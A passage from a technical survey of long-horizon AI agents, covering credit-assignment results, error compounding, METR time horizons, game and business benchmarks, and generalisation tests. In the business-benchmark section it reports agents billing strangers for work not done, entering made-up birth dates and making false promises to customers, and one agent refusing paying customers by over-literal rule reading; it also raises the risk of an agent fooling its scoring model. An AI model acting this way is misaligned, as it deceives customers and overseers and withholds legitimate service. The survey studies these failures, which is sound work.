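| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% (GiGPO) | 91.4% |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.8% (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Self-Guide | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 83.6% | not compared | 95.3% |
| Self-Guide | WebShop | 7 billion | 65.6% | not compared | 80.5% |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 96.0% (HGPO) | 98.2% |
| GACA | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 79.3% (HGPO) | 83.6% |
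| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 billion | 27.7% | 32.1% (SUPO and ECHO) | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 billion | 33.3% | 41.4% (ECHO) | 47.0% |
| Reverse-to-forward | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% (GiGPO) | 96.1% |
| Reverse-to-forward | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 74.0% (CRPS) | 82.6% |

The ALFWorld and WebShop results are weak evidence about long tasks. ALFWorld's test tasks take 8 to 30 steps, according to *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026), and Tan and colleagues' trained agents needed only about six to eight steps on WebShop. ALFWorld scores are also so close to 100% that a better method could barely raise them.

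The comparisons also have problems, because the papers on HCAPO, GACA and the reverse-to-forward curriculum all copied their GRPO figures from earlier work. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GRPO themselves on the same 7-billion-parameter model and got 83.6% on ALFWorld, six points above the copied figure. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by training GRPO and GiGPO three times each on the same sequences of games as its own method.

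GiGPO's results suggest that gains on these tests often don't transfer. It beat GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Yin and colleagues found that it was 5 points ahead of GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model but slightly behind with the smaller one. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, it scored 13.3%, while GRPO scored 34.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that GiGPO helped on FrozenLake, a small grid game, especially when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, it did about as well as GRPO.

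One likely reason is that GiGPO needs the same observation to recur across rollouts, which happens often in a small house or grid but less often on the open web. Even when observations recur, a group may contain only one or two examples of an action. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that rare actions that succeed by luck can then get too much credit. Correcting for this raised GiGPO's success rate by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Small groups are probably more common in longer rollouts, which have more ways to diverge.

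Self-Credit offers the best evidence on longer tasks, because its agents averaged 38 to 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. But the test has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead with the larger model amounts to about five questions. A wasted search also does little harm, since the agent can search again. Credit for a single early step matters more when the agent can't undo that step. *GraphHCA* (2026) includes such a test, the puzzle game Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable and the agent gets no signal until the episode ends.

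## Errors, memory and planning over long tasks

An agent that handles each step well can still fail a long task. The simplest model of this assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that any mistake ruins the task, as a badly pushed box does in Sokoban. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The length at which this chance falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

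An agent with p = 99% has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with p = 99.9% has the same chance of completing about 693. For an 80% chance of success, the 99% agent can manage only 22 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from this formula that progress that looks slow on short tests can mean exponential growth in the length of tasks an agent can finish. Once p is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

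Both assumptions often fail. Agents can repair some mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts, and one mistake can make the next more likely, which makes them harder.

### Repairing mistakes

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Then only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired nothing. This doesn't count the extra steps that repairs take. But to notice a mistake, the agent needs some idea of what the right result looks like, which it often lacks in an unfamiliar environment.

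Meyerson and colleagues took error correction much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which means moving a stack from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 99.9% of moves right and could not correct mistakes would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing. MAKER made no errors. It chooses each move as follows:

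1. Start a fresh call to a language model, show it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for one move.
2. Discard answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong.
3. Repeat until one move is three votes ahead of every other.

If the model picks the right move with probability p and only one wrong move competes with it, the wrong move wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

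1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

For p = 99.8% and k = 3, this is about 8 in a billion, which gives a 99% chance of completing all million moves.

The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes vary from call to call. If it makes the same mistake in a certain position every time, the wrong move wins the vote. The developers also supplied the strategy, and the position contained all the information the model needed. An agent in a new game has neither advantage, and if it gets the rules wrong, all its votes may share the error.

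### When one mistake leads to more

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on.

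This drop in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. Models with over 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this effect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning*. One likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

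Self-conditioning matters mostly in tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because each mistake makes recovery less likely. If the first mistake ruins the task, later ones make no difference.

Models that reason before answering largely avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 when all its earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Its reasoning never referred back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, since it rewards success instead of plausible continuations. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

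A second test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 9,750 steps. These models are from 2025. The numbers can be added in any order, so the task may be easier than one in which each step depends on the last.

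Majority voting on the answers helped only slightly in this second test. MAKER probably gained much more because it votes after every move, before a mistake can affect the next move.

### Telling planning, execution and memory apart

An agent can fail a long task because it made a bad plan, carried out a good plan badly, or no longer had information it needed. People often blame all three on the length of the task. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the task's horizon from the model's context length and the system's long-term memory. An agent can get through a very long task with a short context if its harness summarises well, but even with an enormous context, nothing carries over to the next session unless the harness saves it.

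The running-total test measures execution alone, because the model receives the plan and the dictionary. To test planning alone, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) asked models to write a complete plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, without having to carry it out or remember any results. A program checked each plan. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, but 52.8% when the researchers gave the objects and actions misleading names and left the logic unchanged. It solved about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Planning therefore also gets harder as plans get longer, and success depends partly on whether the problem looks familiar.

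*Learn2Play Bench*, from the first section, isolates the effect of memory. Its agents clearly improved only when the harness kept the record of earlier episodes, which was their only source of information about the games' rules. Removing the history helped in the running-total test, but that history contained nothing useful except the latest total. A good harness would keep what the environment revealed and remove the agent's mistakes, and a later section covers ways to do this.

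Outside controlled tests, the cause of a failure is often harder to identify. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm where an agent bought the supplies and humans served the customers. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it failed to order bread in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, the start-up running the café, suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. This is plausible, but nobody reran the café with a longer context to check, and bad planning could also explain the glove order.

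### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is awkward for real work, because one command can do as much as fifty keystrokes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures length by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. Take the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. Some tasks have only an estimated time.
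2. Run the AI agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the *50% time horizon*, or 80% for a stricter version.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

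A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally because the test has few very long tasks, many of their human completion times are guesses, and the best agents already solve most of the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

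METR then enlarged the test. The full title of its November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new version of the test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

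The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data treating the human times as uncertain. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would mean a range of about 5 to 28 hours, before counting statistical uncertainty. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

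Time horizons are a poor measure of how well an agent explores. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check. Because the agent is told the goal and has usually learned about the tools in pretraining, it rarely has to work out what counts as success or what its actions do. It may still have to investigate, for example when each bug it fixes reveals another. In March 2026, the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games have no instructions, was below 1%.

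### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding-error model to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with every additional 50% horizon:

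chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

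Later data fit the constant-failure-rate model less well. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate predicts about 93 minutes at 80%, so the agent failed more of the shorter tasks than its success on longer ones would suggest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the constant-failure-rate model in results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take people two minutes. Under the model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at 95% of two-minute tasks but only half of 30-minute ones. Difficulty rose steadily outside this range, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to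 five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant failure rate would have given mixed results on nearly all of them. Retrying helps when an agent fails by chance but not when it lacks a skill the task requires.

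### Long games

Games test agents on long tasks with less guidance. NetHack is a dungeon game with thousands of interacting rules, a new map each time and permanent death, and a full game can take tens of thousands of turns. In BALROG, a benchmark of six games, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) measured an agent's progress in NetHack by how deep into the dungeon it got and how experienced its character became. The best model averaged about 1.5% progress. Some models failed to apply what they knew when choosing actions. They correctly answered that eating rotten food is dangerous, then died from eating it in the game. Those models are two years old, so the score does not show how well current models play.

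In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that requires many hours of travel, battles and puzzles. It relied on a harness that gave it information from the game's memory as text and provided separate helpers for finding routes and solving puzzles. According to Google's technical report on the model, the first run took 813 hours, and a second with an improved harness took about half as long.

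The report also describes two problems that built up during play. Once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. False statements could also get into its goals and summaries and stay there for a long time. For example, the agent spent hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later remakes of the game. The mistake came from the agent's prior knowledge and persisted because it was in the agent's notes.

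### Simulated and real businesses

Running a business gives an agent a simple goal but leaves it to decide almost everything else. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents, and they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to when the context filled up, so lost information was probably not the main cause. Self-conditioning would fit the pattern better, but the experiment did not test for it.

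Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and averages five runs per model. On its September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with a final balance of $15,515 ± $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182 ± $2,094. The best models can therefore stay solvent for a simulated year, but in a world with one type of business and rules that stay the same between runs.

Real businesses have been much harder. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and the company voided the invoices. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, one of them for over 40 hours in a row, so the 72-hour figure greatly overstates how long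 these agents worked.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026, used stricter rules and newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a bank account, card payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages, required delivery within 24 hours, and excluded products that customers could simply get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

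| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It also took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including an actor who played Santa and was available in time. Neon worked most independently, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have.

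Fable, the best seller, spent about $1,711 across its five businesses and earned $698, mostly from same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. All its sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, and with the same average sale, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even.

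The test is too small and too short to show whether any of these businesses could have become profitable. Few new businesses run by people would turn a profit in 77 hours either, and the test had no human group for comparison. It does show how rare feedback can be outside simulations. Ten of the 15 businesses never made a sale, so their agents had little evidence about what to change. Even at a 4% purchase rate, a business gets no sales from its first 40 clicks about one time in five, and an agent would have to pay for many more clicks to tell whether the product was bad or the lack of sales was due to chance.

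## Training on many environments and testing on new ones

Agent57's Atari scores come from the same 57 games it trained on, so they don't show how well it would play a new one. Researchers train an agent on some environments and test it on others to find out whether it has learned a skill or only memorised a route.

*Generalisation* means performing well in environments that the agent did not train on. These can come from the same family as the training environments, such as new levels from the same generator, or from a different family, such as a game with different rules. An agent can do very well in new environments from the same family and still fail in those from a different one.

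### The generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes both kinds of test with a *contextual Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment. It consists of the environment's states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. The contextual version adds a *context*, c, which stays fixed throughout an episode and can affect the starting position, the rules, the rewards and what the agent observes. In a game with generated levels, the context is the random number from which the generator builds the level. In a hospital, it could be the patient, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

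The researcher chooses a set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the *generalisation gap* is

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this gap in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. The researchers trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained one more agent on a new random level in every episode. They then tested all the agents on new levels without further training. The table shows the percentage of new levels that each agent solved, and the gap in percentage points, for two network sizes.

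| Training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Gap | Larger network, new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 32.7 | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 70.5% | 27.3 | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 17.1 | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 11.8 | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 1.7 | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.3% | −0.2 |

With 500 training levels, the larger network solved 99.2% of the levels it had trained on but 80.3% of the new ones. With 4,000 levels, the gap almost disappeared.

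An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. After training on 16,000 levels, the smaller network had a gap of only 1.7 points, but it solved fewer new levels than the larger network did after training on 2,000, when the larger network's gap was 6.9 points. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on training levels and new ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

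Games that require exploration needed far more training levels. In a second test by Cobbe and colleagues, the agent navigated random mazes while seeing only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so it had to remember where it had been. The gap was still 11.7 points with 16,000 mazes and fell below one point only with 64,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Procgen, which extends CoinRun to a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing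 that applied to other levels.

Training on more levels sometimes raised the training score too, even though the agent practiced less on each one. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an accidental curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easy levels that it needs for hard ones.

All the levels of a Procgen game share the same rules, and the designers chose to keep the need for exploration and memory low. The benchmark mostly tests whether an agent recognises objects and reacts to them correctly. If an agent does as well on new levels as on its training levels, that is therefore only weak evidence that it could work out unfamiliar rules.

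### Learning to adapt

If the arrow keys do something different in every new level, an agent can adapt by first trying each key and remembering what it does. An agent that always reacts to the same picture in the same way can't do this, however many levels it has trained on. *Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, trains agents to adapt in this way.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training as two nested stages of learning. In the inner stage, the agent adapts to one task from a small amount of experience. The outer stage improves what the agent starts each task with, so that it adapts better. The researcher then tests the agent on tasks it has never seen and measures its performance after it has had time to adapt.

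There are two main families of methods. Gradient-based methods look for starting weights that a few training updates can tailor to a new task. Memory-based methods leave the weights alone during the test, and the agent adapts only through what it remembers. If the agent plays n episodes in each environment, and Gᵢ is its return in episode i, the memory-based objective (leaving out discounting) is to find the weights that maximise

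average over environments of (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)

The agent keeps its memory from one episode to the next and loses it only when the environment changes. Exploration becomes worthwhile because the objective adds up the returns from all the episodes in an environment. Suppose each new environment is a room with four doors, and the agent may open one door per episode. One marked door always gives a reward of 0.4. Of the other three, one gives 1 and two give nothing. With a single episode, the agent should open the marked door, since a random pick among the other three gives only 0.33 on average. With five episodes, opening the marked door every time earns 2, while trying the other doors until one gives a reward and then returning to it earns 4 on average. An agent trained on the five-episode objective can learn the second strategy without any exploration bonus.

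*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used this objective to train a recurrent network. At each step, the network receives the observation, its last action, the last reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over many environments. The trained network then acts as a fast learning algorithm in a new environment, adapting only through changes in its memory.

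On random slot machines with 10 arms and 100 pulls, this agent earned 83.5 coins on average, compared with 82.4 for a tuned version of UCB and 49.9 for random pulling. It had learned to balance exploring and exploiting about as well as an algorithm designed for the purpose. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, it earned 438.9 coins, while UCB earned 457.6 and the Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy, earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that strategy. The network was evidently capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it over the longer horizon.

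### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a few rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The simulator can hide some or all of the rules from the agent, and some rules are dead ends that destroy an object the agent needs.

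The possible goals and rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. The developers combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules to get a pool of 25 billion tasks. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent earns reward only while the goal is met. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. The developers then tested it with up to 13 attempts on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, without changing its weights. On more than 80% of these tasks, its score in the last attempt rose with the number of attempts it was given.

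In one hand-made task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates it, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA spent its first attempts trying different combinations. Once it found the right pair, it collected and combined those objects more and more quickly. With eight attempts, it did almost as well as a version given extra training on the hand-made tasks.

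To compare AdA with people, the developers wrote 30 tasks of this kind and recruited 100 players. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. With more attempts, the median scores of AdA and the players improved at a similar rate. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had practised much longer than the players, training for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of continuous play.

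AdA's failures show how much it depended on that practice. It could not solve a task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the bigger pool. Each test gave AdA new rules, but they were of kinds it had seen in training, so the comparison with people applies only to tasks that resemble XLand's.

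The type of memory also mattered. In XLand, a plain recurrent network like the one in RL² adapted poorly. Networks with attention, which can look back at stored records of earlier moments, did much better.

### Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. An *automatic curriculum* looks for the ones in between. AdA's developers tried two versions. The simpler one, no-op filtering, tests each new task before training on it:

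1. Let the current agent play the task ten times, and let a policy that does nothing play it ten times.
2. Reject the task if doing nothing earns too much reward, or if the agent already does well too often.
3. Accept it only if the agent's scores differ enough from those for doing nothing and vary enough between attempts.

Requiring varied scores serves the same purpose as DAPO's filter for language models, which discards groups of attempts that all pass or all fail.

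The other version, *prioritised level replay*, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. It keeps sampling new tasks, and a new task replaces the lowest-ranked one in the archive if its estimated regret is higher. Calculating the true regret would require knowing the best possible return for every task, so the developers used the average size of the temporal-difference error δ, which measures how far the agent's value estimates are from what happens next.

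This error is small both on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks that are far too hard for it, because in both cases the agent predicts its rewards correctly. It is largest on tasks where the agent succeeds some of the time. The method counts only the error from the last attempt, because exploration causes large errors in the early attempts even when the agent is doing the right thing. In an environment with random rewards, the method could run into a version of the noisy-television problem, because the errors would never go away.

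Both methods clearly beat picking tasks at random. Prioritised level replay worked better than the other method, especially when the agent had many attempts. The chosen tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selected for complexity.

Other methods create new tasks instead of choosing from existing ones. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes small random changes to obstacle courses that its agents are learning to cross. It keeps a changed course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, so the courses and the agents develop together.

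### Unseen games and generated worlds

An agent built on a language model can enter a new environment with knowledge that AdA would have to learn from scratch. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on a small Gemini model. It sees the screen, receives an instruction such as "craft a stone axe", and controls the keyboard and mouse. The developers first trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. It trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. In these ten environments, it roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor and came close to experienced players.

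To test generalisation, the developers kept ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and 50 Minecraft tasks out of training. The human baseline came from players who knew video games in general but had never played these two. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent generalised well to unseen environments, though neither game was completely unfamiliar. ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting and building, as several of the training games do. Minecraft is widely discussed online, so the Gemini model already had a lot of information about it. The agent also received its goal in words, so it didn't have to work out what counted as success.

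The developers also put the agent into worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates a 3D environment from a text description or a picture and updates it as the player moves. Genie 3 can create new environments, whereas DreamerV3's world model learns to imitate an existing one. Developers therefore have a practically unlimited supply of scenes that cannot have been in the agent's training data.

Genie 3 doesn't supply goals or rewards, so other models have to. In SIMA 2's self-improvement loop, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, another model scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent learned new skills this way in environments it had not trained in. However, the agent might learn to fool the scoring model, as other models have done with process reward models. The generated worlds may also be less varied than they look,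 since walking works the same way on a beach as on a city street.

Developers can generate training tasks for reasoning models in a similar way. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a loop in which a model writes new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solves them, has a program check the solutions, and trains on the reasoning that worked. The loop can produce millions of tasks. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of grid puzzles, combined generated puzzles with further training during the test. It scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The same approach can produce imitations of interactive games, and ARC Prize tries to keep gains from such targeted training off its official leaderboard.

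### Language models driving a robot

Robots are a harder test of transfer because general-purpose language models have had little training in moving a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The test was 100 episodes, ten per task, in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

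The procedure resembles RL²'s, except that the agent's memory is text and programs instead of the state of a recurrent network. A model's score combines what it learned in practice with what it could already do, and separating them would require a run without practice. With only 100 episodes, chance could shift a score by up to about ten points either way. The new scenes came from tasks the model had practised, so the test measures transfer to new contexts, not to new tasks.

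Language models have improved quickly at controlling robots. In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every network designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also tracked the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completed in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% by November.

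### When hidden tasks resemble public ones

Keeping the test tasks secret used to be the standard protection against memorisation, but information about the test can still get into a model's training data, which is called *contamination*. The clearest sign that secrecy isn't enough comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models receive the grids as numbers, with one number for each colour.

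*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code that ARC puzzles use. Even if the model had known the ten colours, it would have matched both numbers correctly by chance only one time in 90. It had almost certainly learned the code from ARC data during training and recognised the format.

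The model could have learned the code from public puzzles and discussions of them, so this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the developers had targeted the benchmark or included the data in training by accident, or measure how much the data raised the score.

ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles are similar to its public ones, much as CoinRun's test levels are similar to its training levels. The CoinRun agent with unlimited training levels did as well on test levels as on training levels, and it didn't need to adapt during the test because its training had covered the whole family of levels. A model that trains on millions of ARC-like puzzles can also score well without adapting. Its score would reflect a real and useful ability to solve such puzzles, but would be weak evidence of how it handles a kind of puzzle it has never seen.

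### What a sound test needs

The test environments therefore have to be hidden and work differently from any public examples. *ARC-AGI-3* used program length as a practical check on whether two games were too similar. If one program could play both games and was at most half as long as two separate programs put together, the games probably had too much in common. Most of the hidden games' mechanics also don't appear in the public ones.

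A test also needs a baseline score from an agent that acts at random. Without one, a lucky agent can appear to understand the environment. On the first level of one public game in *ARC-AGI-3*, random play wins one time in 355, so an agent with 1,000 random attempts would win at least once 94% of the time. The designers accept this on introductory levels, but on the rest they limit random play to one win in 10,000 attempts, which lowers the chance of at least one win in 1,000 attempts to at most about 10%.

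A human baseline shows that the environments can be solved and how much experience that should take. Baselines differ in how much preparation the players had. AdA's human players had practised on 23 tasks, and SIMA 2's had received written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3's games had neither and had to discover the rules themselves, which makes this baseline the most relevant to unfamiliar environments. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

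Finally, the test has to limit how much the agent can interact with the environment, because with enough attempts an agent can solve many games by systematic search, as in the example of the combination lock with a warning light. AdA had at most 13 attempts per task, and the humanoid's controllers had five practice episodes. ARC-AGI-3 stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human player. That limit covers only actions that affect the game and doesn't restrict how long an agent can reason between moves. Two agents with the same score may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

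## How language-model agents explore when the rules are unknown

Suppose an agent has to open a safe in an unfamiliar house, where the owner has left a note with the code in a drawer. The agent can fail by never opening the drawer, or by reading the note and still guessing. It can also fail by turning two dials at once, so that when it hears a click it doesn't know which dial caused it. Or it can discover that shaking the safe makes a few coins fall out, and keep doing that instead of trying to open it.

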